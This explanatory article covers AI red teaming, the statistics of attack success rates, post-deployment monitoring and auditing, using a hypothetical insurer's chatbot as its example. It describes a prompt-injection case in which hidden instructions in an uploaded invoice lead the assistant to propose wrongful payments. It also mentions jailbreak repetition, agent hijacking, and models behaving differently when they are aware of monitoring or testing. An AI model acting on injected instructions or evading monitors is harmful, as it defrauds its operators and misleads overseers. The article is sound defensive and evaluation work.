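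The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. In its summary, CSET (2025) observes that most exercises examine single models, although many of the harms people worry about arise when a model exchanges data with other services. Companies test whole systems less often, partly because doing so takes more time and more kinds of expertise.

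The insurer's system also includes people, and the red team can test them without writing any adversarial prompts. It could send 100 proposed payments to the approving employees late on a Friday, five of them plainly wrong, and count how many of the five they approve. If they approve four, the company has learned that its main safeguard against a manipulated assistant is weak.

### What two successes in fifty tries mean

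The invoice finding proves that the failure can happen. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming a kind of "existence proof", and distinguish it from attempts to measure how safe a system is. A persistent attacker needs only the proof. If tries are independent and each has a 4 percent chance, the probability of at least one success in 50 tries is

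1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87 percent. The attacker would need 25 tries on average for the first success. If the insurer blocks an account after three suspicious invoices, the chance falls to about 12 percent per account, although the assistant is no harder to fool than before.

Both assumptions in that calculation need checking. Two successes in 50 tries give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 14 percent for the true rate, so the chance of at least one success in another 50 tries could be anywhere from about 22 percent to nearly 100 percent. The attempts may also not be independent. Suppose the attack always works on the 4 percent of accounts that hold an old type of policy and never works on the others. A randomly chosen policyholder who tries 50 times on one account then still has only a 4 percent chance of success. The testers can distinguish these situations by repeating the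 attack many times on each of several accounts.

The failure rate in ordinary use also depends on how often customers upload an invoice with hidden instructions, so none of these figures measures it. If one conversation in a million contains such an invoice, and the attack works 4 percent of the time, the insurer should expect one wrongful payment in about three and a half years. If a fraud ring learns of the trick, there could be several a day. The red team cannot know which of these to expect. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a tester who has obtained a harmful answer of any kind often cannot say how likely it is to occur again.

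Attack prompts also differ from everyday chatbot messages. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public collections of attack prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures of similarity in wording and meaning, prompts within the collections were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The attack prompts may still resemble what real attackers write, but Kaur could not test this because there was no large public collection of real attacks.

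Comparing one attack success rate with another is often a mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported an 89 percent success rate for its own attack method and 31 percent for a rival, but counted 392 responses per harmful request for its own method and only one for the rival. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so much of the reported advantage could have come from repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave an older model, Llama 2 7B, plain harmful requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and got a harmful answer at least once for 83 percent of them. In another study, the best of 17 specialised methods scored 88 percent on that model, although with a different judge.

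In NIST's work on agent hijacking, average success also rose from 57 to 80 percent when testers repeated their attacks, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. Both numbers are correct, but anyone who quotes one has to say how many tries the test allowed. The insurer's board should therefore hear "2 of 50 tries, same file, same version" rather than "a 4 percent failure rate".

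### How much a clean exercise proves

If testers make 100 attempts and find nothing, they can't use the rule of three to limit the failure rate to 3 percent. The rule requires independent cases, and each attempt depended on the one before. Kaur argues that an expert who makes 100 such attempts has run one trial. A second trial would require a different tester to start again without knowing anything about the first one's work.

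One trial can still be strong evidence if the testers are good at distinguishing a dangerous system from an acceptable one. Let *q*₁ be the probability that an exercise finds a serious failure when the assistant is dangerous, and *q*₀ the probability that it reports one when the assistant is acceptable. A clean exercise then raises the odds that the assistant is acceptable by the factor

(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)

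Kaur's illustrative values are 0.9 for *q*₁ and 0.1 for *q*₀, which give a factor of 9. A manager who thought the two possibilities equally likely would be 90 percent confident in the assistant after a clean report. A fixed test that has to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. But if the testers also report a serious failure in 85 percent of acceptable systems, perhaps because they count every rude sentence, the factor falls to 1.5 and the manager's confidence rises only to 60 percent. Clean reports from five separate exercises like that would together provide less evidence than one clean report under Kaur's values.

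Few companies know these probabilities. To estimate *q*₁, Kaur proposes a positive control, a reference system known to have the weakness. The insurer could hide known faults in several copies of the assistant and count how many faults new testers find. CSET similarly suggests running the same exercise on a version without safeguards. If the testers cannot get harmful output even from that version, their failure against the protected one is little evidence that the safeguards work. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, so these controls tend to overstate the red team's ability. Without any control, though, management can judge the testers only by their reputation.

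### Automated attacks and public exercises

A company can have another model write the attacks, read the replies and try again, thousands of times overnight. A further model, the judge, usually decides which attempts succeeded, and it makes mistakes just as automatic graders do in routine tests. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that small changes in the style or format of an answer can significantly affect the judge's verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time. A judge that is right 80 percent of the time on both can still produce average measured failure rates of 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other, if it makes different kinds of mistake on each. For the invoice attack, the insurer can avoid much of this problem by checking the log for a payment proposal,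 which requires no judgement about wording.

An automated exercise can be either red teaming or routine testing. If the program uses each reply to choose its next attack, it is searching adaptively, as a human tester would. Once the insurer saves 5,000 of those attacks, fixes the scoring and a threshold, and reruns the same set after every update, it has a routine test made of hostile cases. That test is useful for comparing versions and noticing when an old weakness returns, but it no longer searches for new ones.

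*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents, built on 22 leading models, to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3 percent. The organisers then used the data to build a fixed benchmark, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time across the agents tested. The benchmark's rate was probably so much higher because it used attacks that had already been found, while participants in the competition were still searching for them. Neither rate is an estimate of how often those agents break rules for ordinary users.

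A fixed set of attacks also becomes less useful over time. Developers train their models to resist known attacks, sometimes without removing the underlying weakness, so the score improves faster than the security. NIST therefore wants security evaluations to keep evolving, and recommends competitions as one way to do this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition about attacks like the insurer's invoice. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and British government institutes helped write the paper.

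Public exercises can also bring in people a company would not think to hire. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three, all from late 2024. NIST's ARIA pilot was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. The second exercise drew on the pilot's 30 highest scorers, who attacked office software from four companies at a security conference. The third, run with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries, and its results helped build new benchmarks.

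Kennedy and colleagues had in mind the criticism that in-house teams are too uniform and look for harms in the developer's categories rather than the users'. For example, the *Systematic Review* cites a benchmark on which safeguards that seemed effective in English were easy to bypass in Mandarin. A fifth of the insurer's customers write in Spanish, so it could invite some of them to attack the copy with invented records. Kennedy and colleagues also think public exercises can help smaller companies that build on other firms' models and cannot afford a red team. But participants with an hour each will mostly find problems that are quick to find, so the insurer would still need its fraud investigator.

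### Three meanings of "red teaming"

When a law or contract requires red teaming, whether an exercise counts depends on how the term is defined. Spring and Bawa, writing for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, define AI red teaming as "third-party safety and security evaluation" and treat it as part of TEVV. If that definition is read literally, the insurer's employees cannot red team their own assistant, however skilled they are. An advantage of the definition is that customers can know outsiders took part.

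Majumdar and colleagues use "red teaming" to mean a critical-thinking exercise that begins before anyone builds anything and continues through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. At the beginning, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. The insurer's lawyers and claims managers could have joined that discussion and might have decided to keep payments out of the assistant altogether. The invoice attack would then have had nothing to exploit. Under this definition, a company that first calls in attackers a week before launch has left out most of the work. The drawback of the broader definition is that a meeting that changes a plan leaves no transcript to reproduce, and outsiders will find it harder to verify than a logged attack. Majumdar and colleagues agree with the agency that red teaming belongs in TEVV, but disagree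 about how much it should cover and when it should happen.

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Singapore's AI Safety Institute hosts on its website, lists "red-team testing" among the kinds of evaluation it does not cover. It also excludes automated red teaming, such as checks of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The exclusion implies nothing about the value of red teaming, but it matters to buyers because a supplier can follow the guide fully without doing any adversarial testing.

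When its supplier reports that a model "has been red teamed", the insurer still has to ask who attacked which version, with what access, for how long, and whether the work began before or after the main design decisions, because these details matter more than agreement on the term.

### The charge of "security theater"

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* says that red teaming can be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk would "verge on security theater". Security theater means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

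The six exercises it examined give the accusation some support. All of them found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half resulted in published examples of what the testers had found, and the developers often gave few details of repairs, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had dealt with the risks. The paper also says that employees may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests, while outside testers may recommend it but usually lack the power to make it happen, so red teaming could become a stamp of approval.

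Red teaming may have been useful even though no release was stopped, since a company can repair a fault and then launch, as the insurer might with the invoice. Because the records are missing, neither the developers nor their critics can show whether the repairs were adequate. The paper also found that in all six cases red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which it would not have done if it were only theater. However, six cases from public reports, the latest of them from 2023, cannot show how companies work in 2026.

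Bullwinkel and colleagues partly answer the critics by describing repeated rounds of attack and repair on real products, but this is the company's own account of its work. Majumdar and colleagues come close to agreeing with the critics. They say red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the findings, ranks them by risk, acts on them and verifies the fixes, though they do not expect a company to fix everything.

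CSET's recommendations cover measurement, scope, transparency and incentives. Better measurement would include, for example, tracking how much testers have to change a prompt to get past the safeguards of successive versions. A wider scope would mean testing whole systems and supplementing red teaming with limited releases to real users. Both changes would make an exercise more informative, but neither answers the charge that red teaming is theater, because a company can still ignore the findings. Transparency answers that charge more directly, since outsiders who can see how a company ran the exercise can judge whether it was serious. Companies have a fair objection to publishing working attacks, but they can disclose the number and severity of the findings, the progress of repairs and the areas nobody examined without giving attackers much help. On incentives, CSET discusses making developers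 liable for harm, but concedes that such harm is hard to quantify and that liability may not make companies more open.

The insurer's directors do not need new rules to pick a serious finding and ask to see the repair and the retest. The accusation is fair if the invoice attack has neither after three months and the company's website still advertises the assistant as "red teamed".

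## What does monitoring add once a system is in use?

Monitoring shows a company what people ask the system, how it answers, and whether either has changed since the tests. The company could not have collected this evidence before release. The insurer's claims staff and red team had to guess what customers would do. Once the assistant is live, the insurer has 20,000 real conversations a day, but its reviewers can read only 200 of them, and nobody has written down the right answers to check the assistant's against.

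*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report numbered AI 800-4, catalogues problems that practitioners report with monitoring, but does not test any monitoring method. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers sorted the experts' remarks and extracts from the papers by theme.

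Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. For each category, the table gives one signal the insurer could track and one difficulty from the workshops or papers.

| Category | Question | A signal at the insurer | A reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of reviewed answers about cover that are wrong | Few reliable sets of right answers to compare with |
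| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Share of replies that take more than five seconds | Logs scattered across separate systems |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Share of customers who ask an employee the same question within a week | Customers ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Number of uploaded files with hidden instructions | A model may behave differently when it is aware of monitoring |
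| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Number of payments above $500 without a recorded approval | Rules change and differ from place to place |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Gap between Spanish and English speakers in how many abandon a claim | Incident records can miss small harms spread over thousands of people |

Some gaps affect every category. Practitioners told NIST that they lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods and that companies shared little information about incidents. They had not settled who should monitor a system, how often, how to divide the work between software and people, or how monitoring relates to auditing. When NIST published the report in March 2026, it said it was still evaluating how best to help.

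Participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easy to get. The insurer can measure response times automatically, but someone has to read an answer to know whether it is right. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organisations can reliably assess the quality of live output beyond error rates and delays. An insurer in that position could see no warnings on its dashboard while 300 customers a day get wrong answers.

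### From a conversation to a decision

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Software does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still do much of the work of deciding what to watch, finding the cause of a problem and choosing a remedy.

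The insurer's monitoring starts with a log of each conversation. The log stores the messages, the model version and instructions in force, the policy documents the search returned, the customer records the assistant opened, the filter's result and any decision by an approving employee. The insurer needs more than the final reply because the assistant could explain a policy correctly after opening another customer's file. The log also helps the insurer find the cause of an error, such as whether an answer about flood cover was wrong because the search returned last year's terms or because the model misread this year's.

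Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, and the most common challenge, reported by 31 of them, was locating a fault among connected components. None of the sources covered a whole system, from incoming data through the model and its use of tools to the servers and the business outcome. The insurer can make faults easier to diagnose by giving each conversation one reference number that appears in its own records, the supplier's and the bank's.

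Reviewers then read a sample. If they read 200 randomly chosen conversations a day, they can fairly estimate how often common errors occur. At an error rate of 1.5 percent, they will find about three a day. Random sampling is a poor way to catch rare failures. If 20 of the day's 20,000 conversations contain a serious failure, the reviewers will find one about every five days.

Reviewers can improve their chances of finding failures by reading more of the conversations where failure is likely or costly. Suppose they read 50 of the 200 daily conversations about floods and 150 of the other 19,800. Each flood conversation in the sample then represents 4 conversations, and each of the others represents 132. The insurer has to apply these weights when it calculates an overall error rate, or a high error rate in flood conversations will inflate the result.

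Automatic classifiers can check every conversation. Some are simple rules, such as one that flags any reply containing an address that isn't in the customer's record. Others are models that assess whether a conversation resembles a known kind of failure.

Complaints show the insurer consequences that no reviewer can see in a transcript, such as a hotel bill the customer had to pay herself. But if the assistant wrongly tells a customer she has no cover, she may believe it and never complain. The insurer could phone a few randomly chosen customers each week and ask what they understood and what they did next.

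All these signals need thresholds and someone who must act when they are crossed. One workshop participant told NIST that the plan for handling anomalies detected by monitoring was unclear. NIST's *Manage*, part of a playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework, recommends deciding in advance which results will lead the company to bypass or deactivate a system, and who is responsible for doing so. It also recommends making backup arrangements, preserving evidence and setting criteria for returning a repaired component to use. NIST plans to update the playbook after it revises the framework.

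At the insurer, the duty manager might have to switch off record lookups at once, without asking the product team, after one confirmed disclosure of another customer's data. After three confirmed wrong answers on the same topic in a day, employees might take over questions on that topic until someone finds the cause.

Withdrawing the whole assistant is harder, and a switch that worked when the release covered 1 percent of conversations may be useless at full scale. If an employee can handle 50 conversations a day, the insurer would need 400 employees to take over all 20,000, and it may have moved those people to other work. It would need only 80 to take over the 4,000 flood conversations that follow a storm. The insurer should therefore build separate switches for topics and functions, and regularly check that enough trained employees are available to take over.

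### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 0.1 percent of the daily conversations, or 20, contain a serious failure. A classifier catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In one day it produces

- 0.90 × 20 = 18 real alerts
- 0.01 × 19,980 ≈ 200 false alerts

Only 18 of the 218 alerts are real, or about one in twelve. In general, if *π* is the share of conversations with a serious failure, *s* the share of failures the classifier catches and *f* the share of other conversations it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are real is

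*sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

Most alerts are false because there are 999 ordinary conversations for every serious failure. A classifier that caught all 20 failures would add only two real alerts and still raise 200 false ones. For half of the alerts to be real at the original catch rate, the insurer would have to reduce the share of ordinary conversations wrongly flagged from 1 percent to about 0.09 percent.

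If an employee needs six minutes to check an alert, 218 alerts take about 22 hours. If each person can read carefully for six hours per shift, the insurer would need nearly four people every day of the week, or at least five full-time posts before holidays and sick leave. It would still need its existing reviewers to read the daily sample.

The work is also monotonous. Each of four reviewers would check about 55 alerts a day and find four or five real failures. If the product team then fixed the assistant so that only two serious failures a day remained, the classifier would still raise about 202 alerts a day, and fewer than one in a hundred would be real. Reviewers who keep dismissing false alerts are likely to dismiss a real one eventually. Fifteen sources in Naveed and colleagues' review report problems with alert quality or thresholds, including engineers becoming desensitised to alerts.

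Adding a short check before the full review reduces the workload. Suppose an employee spends one minute on each alert, keeping 95 percent of the real ones and dismissing 90 percent of the false ones. About 17 real and 20 false alerts then go on to the six-minute review.

| | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that get a full review | 218 | 37 |
| Real failures among them | 18 | 17 |
| Serious failures missed | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
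| Staff time a day | 22 hours | 7 hours |

The insurer saves two thirds of the staff time and misses about one more serious failure a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the type of failure. Management might skip the quick check for alerts about possible disclosures of personal data and use it for everything else. A second model could replace the employee in the quick check and save more time, but it may flag the same harmless conversations as the first classifier did. The insurer should measure the second model's performance on real alerts before relying on it.

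The alerts do not show how many failures the classifier misses. If reviewers read 200 randomly chosen unflagged conversations a day, they would find a missed failure about once every 50 days. The insurer can estimate the miss rate faster by planting known failures among the conversations sent to the classifier, just as it planted failures to measure its red team's skill.

A company that buys a monitoring tool should run this check before deciding how many reviewers to hire. The 90 percent and 1 percent in this example are assumptions, and a supplier's figures may be little better supported. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated the approach in live use. For generative AI, which includes chatbots, much of the evidence consists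 of vendors' claims.

### Detecting drift

Classifiers check individual conversations for failures, but the insurer can detect drift only by comparing many conversations over time. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish several kinds of change. Their paper concerns medical prediction models, but two of its categories are useful for the insurer. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the right response to each stays the same, as when a storm brings more questions about floods. In concept drift, the right response changes, as when new flood terms take effect. The insurer had both problems after the November storm.

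One common measure of change in the mix is the population stability index, which adds up a term for each category:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

A category whose share has not changed adds nothing, and one whose share has risen or fallen adds a positive amount. Suppose the insurer sorts its conversations into four topics and compares the day after the storm with a normal month.

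| Topic | Normal share | Share after the storm | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood cover | 1% | 20% | 0.569 |
| Other questions about cover | 49% | 35% | 0.047 |
| Claims | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Payments and customer records | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Total | | | 0.63 |

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives a rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means very slight change and one above 0.2 means significant change. A value of 0.63 gives the insurer good reason to check the assistant's flood answers the same day.

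The index is less useful for small but risky topics. Suppose flood questions had only tripled, from 1 to 3 percent, while the share of other questions about cover fell by the same amount. The index would be about 0.02, although 600 customers a day would now be asking about floods instead of 200. A separate count of flood questions would show the change immediately.

With this much data, ordinary significance tests have the opposite fault and can flag changes too small to matter. If payments and records rose from 20 to 21 percent of 20,000 conversations, a standard test would show that chance alone was very unlikely to explain the rise, but the change might not matter. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, discuss this problem in bank lending, where the index is close to an industry standard. They also say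 rules of thumb like the one above are hard to justify statistically. The insurer could instead look at how much the index normally varies from week to week and set its threshold above that range.

Measuring the mix of questions cannot show whether the answers are right. If the insurer changes its terms overnight and customers ask the same questions as before, the index stays at zero even though some answers that were correct are now wrong. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose separately testing whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed amount, then searching for the groups affected.

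That test often requires reviewing many conversations. Suppose the assistant's accuracy falls from 98.5 to 97.5 percent. Reviewers need to read about 1,100 random conversations to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the drop, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. That takes them five and a half days, during which the assistant gives about 1,100 more wrong answers than it would have at its earlier accuracy. If all the additional errors are in the 4,000 daily conversations about floods, reviewers who focus on those can detect the problem by reading fewer than 100, which takes half a day. An overall average doesn't show where errors are concentrated, so the insurer should also report results by topic and language.

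### Why the right answer may arrive late

A reviewer can check an explanation of cover against the policy within minutes, but some outcomes take much longer to check. If the assistant proposes paying for a repair, the insurer may not know whether the claim was genuine until an assessor has visited the house and reported, perhaps six weeks later. In du Pisanie and colleagues' example, a bank has to wait 12 months to compare predicted defaults with actual ones, so banks use the stability index as an early warning.

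Other outcomes never become known. A customer wrongly told she had no cover may never file the claim that would have exposed the mistake. Intervention can also prevent the insurer from learning the outcome, as Naveed and colleagues point out. If an employee blocks a suspicious payment, the insurer may never find out whether it was fraudulent, so it will have outcomes only for the payments that employees let through.

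In the meantime the insurer can use substitute measures, such as how often customers repeat a question or ask to speak to an employee. Fewer requests for an employee may mean that the answers have improved, or that a new screen layout has hidden the button for requesting one. When the real outcomes come in, the insurer should check whether the substitutes predicted them, and drop those that did not.

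### Privacy, cost and harm already done

Monitoring creates a privacy risk. The log contains home addresses, injuries and family disputes, and a monitoring tool run by an outside company may receive all of it. One workshop participant said it was difficult to give a company a clear view of its system without invading users' privacy. Removing names helps, but timestamps and details of what someone did can still identify them.

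The insurer can limit the intrusion by removing identifying details before reviewers read a conversation, keeping the tool on its own servers and recording who opens which log. It can also delete most transcripts early and keep only daily counts. But if it deletes every transcript after 30 days and learns the outcome of a claim after six weeks, it can't check what the assistant told that customer. As a compromise, it can keep a protected record of every proposed payment and of a small random sample of conversations until the outcomes are known, and tell customers that it does so. Customers still lose some privacy, so the insurer should be able to say which failures it expects to catch.

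Monitoring also costs money, and workshop participants said that some organisations avoid it for that reason. The insurer can spend in proportion to the possible harm, for example by checking every payment and every opened customer record but only a sample of questions about office hours. Naveed and colleagues describe cheaper techniques, including smaller models trained to imitate an expensive grader and sampling that adapts to the situation. These reduce computing costs but do less to reduce the work of employees who have to investigate, and 30 of the 94 sources report organisational and skill gaps. If the insurer cannot afford to review the alerts on payments, it should ask whether the assistant ought to propose payments at all.

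The most serious objection to monitoring is that it detects harm after it has happened. Dolin and colleagues note that in medicine, significant harm may occur before clinicians notice that a model has declined. The insurer can prevent some of this harm with two changes. It can hold each payment for a day to give a reviewer time to stop a bad one. It can also run the classifier before the assistant sends a reply and pass flagged conversations to an employee. With the error rates above, about 200 customers a day would then wait for an employee unnecessarily, and every other customer would wait slightly longer while the classifier ran. This is a small burden for stopping 18 serious failures.

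Monitoring can limit the damage when prevention fails. If the log records which document each answer relied on, the insurer can find every customer who received last year's flood terms, correct the advice and pay for any losses. But the insurer cannot undo the disclosure of someone's medical history. For irreversible harms, it needs controls that work before the assistant acts. Monitoring then mainly shows whether those controls still work.

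Testing also cannot find every problem before a system is in use. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. NIST said the proof supports a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating.

### Monitoring a model bought from someone else

The insurer can observe how its supplier's model behaves, even though it cannot inspect the model itself and the supplier may change it without saying so. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes recording how a model's responses are distributed under given conditions and measuring how far later responses depart from that record. This requires no access to the model's internal workings.

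For example, the insurer could put the same 100 questions to the assistant 20 times each before launch and find that it answers 85 percent of the time, refuses 5 percent and hands over to an employee 10 percent. It could then repeat this every week. This is a routine test rather than monitoring, but it helps the insurer interpret its monitoring data. If refusals rise both among real customers and on the fixed questions, the assistant has probably changed. If they rise only among real customers, the customers are probably asking different questions. The insurer should compare each week's results with the original record as well as with the previous week's, because a slow change may look harmless from one week to the next.

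The insurer cannot learn from this monitoring why the system's behaviour changed. If refusals triple while its own instructions, documents and filter stay the same, it can suspect the model and either return to an earlier version, if the supplier offers one, or send the affected topics to employees. It needs the supplier's help to explain the change fully, so the contract should require the supplier to announce changes, keep old versions available for a time and report incidents that other customers have had. NIST's playbook lists irregular releases and sparse documentation as warning signs in a supplier.

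The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2025), has published an opinion on AI governance that covers record-keeping and human oversight. According to a note on the opinion by AAE (2025), the association of Europe's actuaries, European insurers remain responsible for AI systems they obtain from outside suppliers, and EIOPA's suggested measures include due diligence and contract clauses.

The supplier also misses some problems. It can watch for misuse across thousands of business customers, but Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers do not know how others use their models unless deployers tell them. Only the insurer can see that a plausible answer about flood cover came from last year's policy. If it reports such cases, after removing personal details, the supplier can check whether other customers have the same problem. Monitoring that relies on a model's written reasoning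 also has limits, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

Some AI use never reaches the insurer's logs. Workshop participants described employees who have an approved AI tool but use personal accounts for certain questions. If a claims handler pastes a customer's medical letter into a private chatbot account, monitoring of the approved tool will not record it. The insurer would have to look for such use separately, by asking staff why they avoid the approved tool and checking which outside services its computers contact. Neither step will reveal what happens on an employee's own phone.

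## What does an audit establish, and how independent must the auditor be?

Most evidence from routine testing, red teaming and monitoring comes from people who work for the insurer or depend on it for business. A director, customer or regulator who wants to rely on that evidence has to decide whether to trust those people. An audit provides a judgement from someone with less at stake.

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, require an audit to be independent, use stated criteria, have an identified target and aim at accountability. A study of fairness that examines no particular system therefore does not count as an audit.

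### The parts of an audit

Suppose the insurer's procedure requires a tester to check the fix before anyone closes a red-team or monitoring finding. The insurer also promises customers on its website that it retests every fix. The board wants to know whether this is true.

The auditor first needs criteria, the standards for judging the company. Here they come from the insurer's own procedure. The auditor and the company should settle them before anyone sees the evidence. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil rights group, describes what can happen otherwise. A monitor reviewing the lending company Upstart for discrimination reached a deadlock with the company over how to decide whether a fairer and equally accurate lending model existed. They disagreed about how to treat statistical uncertainty. The insurer's procedure has a similar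 gap, because it doesn't specify how many clean runs a retest needs.

An audit's scope sets out which systems and which period the auditor will examine. If it covers only the customer assistant, the auditor will learn nothing about a second version that employees use to search all customer records. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness" and warn that an audit of a company's most visible product can miss a riskier one elsewhere.

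A product manager's assurance that the team retests everything is weak evidence. A signed form is better, and the test system's log is better still if the product team cannot edit it.

In the conclusion, the auditor states how far the evidence meets the criteria and what the audit did not examine. If the insurer refuses to hand over the logs, the auditor should report the refusal. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason, as standards for financial audits already provide. In the follow-up, the insurer corrects any failures and the auditor returns to check.

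### Outputs, processes and claims

An auditor can examine what the assistant produces, how the company works, or whether a particular public statement is true. To audit outputs, the auditor might draw conversations from the log and have insurance specialists compare the answers with the policies. To audit processes, the auditor would check whether the insurer follows its procedure for closing findings. To audit a claim, the auditor starts from the company's exact words and looks for evidence that supports or contradicts them.

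A company can do well in one of these audits and badly in another. For example, the insurer may have retested every fix while the assistant still quotes last year's flood terms, because nobody recorded that fault as a finding. Or the website may give the correct accuracy figure, 98.5 percent, but say it was measured "in independent tests" when the insurer's own staff ran the test.

An auditor may also rerun the insurer's tests, mainly to check whether the company's evidence supports its claims. Suppose the assistant's true accuracy is 97.5 percent, which is below the insurer's requirement. It still has about an 18 percent chance of passing a fresh set of 1,000 questions by scoring 980 or more. If the product team tries five sets and reports only the best score, the chance of a reported pass rises to about 63 percent. An auditor who reruns the reported set may well see another pass, since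 the assistant will tend to get the same questions right, but the test logs would show the four other attempts.

### What sixty clean files prove

The auditor draws 60 closed findings at random and finds a record of a retest for every one. The formula used for test conversations without a serious failure gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 4.9 percent on the share of findings without a retest. If the insurer closed 2,000 findings during the year, up to about 95 could have lacked a retest.

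A sample of this size will probably reveal widespread neglect but can easily miss occasional lapses. If 1 percent of findings had no retest, the auditor would have only a 45 percent chance of drawing any of them. To lower the upper bound to 1 percent, the auditor would have to check 299 files and find no missing retests.

The website says that the company retests every fix. Finding no exceptions in 60 files does not prove this claim, although a single exception would disprove it. The auditor can report that the sample contained no exceptions and that the true share of missing retests is probably below 4.9 percent. Management may be tempted to overstate this as "auditors confirmed that we retest every fix".

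The bound also depends on how the auditor obtained the files. If the product team chose the 60, there is no bound. If the team knew a week ahead which files the auditor would ask for, it could have filled gaps in them, so the auditor should compare the dates on the forms with those in the test system. The list of closed findings may also be incomplete. To check, the auditor has to start from another source, such as 60 serious customer complaints, and see whether each led to a finding.

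A retest can also be inadequate. After the repair for the invoice attack, for example, the testers made 50 clean runs when they needed 74. An auditor who checks only whether a retest happened will accept that file. The insurer followed its procedure, so the auditor's most useful recommendation may be to change it.

### Scope and independence

Bogen sorts assessments by scope and independence, and divides scope into four levels. An exploratory inquiry into the insurer's assistant would look for any way it might harm people, including ways nobody has listed. A structured inquiry would work through a fixed list, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and financial loss. A focused inquiry would investigate one of these harms by several methods, perhaps interviewing Spanish-speaking customers and comparing their results with those of English speakers. A specific inquiry would calculate one measure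 and compare it with a threshold.

Narrow inquiries are more likely to lead to action, because everyone can see whether a number is above or below the threshold. But they miss harms outside the measure, so Bogen recommends using broad inquiries to decide what to measure and continuing them once the measure is in place.

An auditor's independence ranges from low, for a team that assesses its own product, to high, for an outsider whom the company can neither direct nor silence. The scope of the audit varies separately. The insurer's product team can calculate a very specific measure, and a journalist can explore the assistant without a list of things to check.

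More independent auditors tend to have less access. The people closest to a system can see its internal records, talk frankly to colleagues and test it before launch, but outsiders have reason to discount what they report. A journalist has more credibility but may see only the public product.

A contract can reduce this trade-off. Bogen compares two audits of companies that sell hiring software. HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA and published the resulting report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement to see it and could not tell from the report how much influence HireVue had over the wording. The other company, pymetrics, engaged academic researchers, who published the contract, the audit protocol and the budget. The company paid their university through a research grant before they delivered any results, and the contract barred it from editing the findings except to protect proprietary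 information. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement as an apparent conflict of interest.

Legal powers can reduce the trade-off further. In a settlement over discriminatory housing advertisements, the US Justice Department required Meta to hire an outside reviewer to check its compliance reports every quarter. Meta could propose the reviewer, but the government could object and ask a court to choose someone else. The settlement also listed the information Meta had to provide. Few companies face such a settlement, so most audits depend on what the company agrees to show.

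### Internal auditors, hired firms and uninvited researchers

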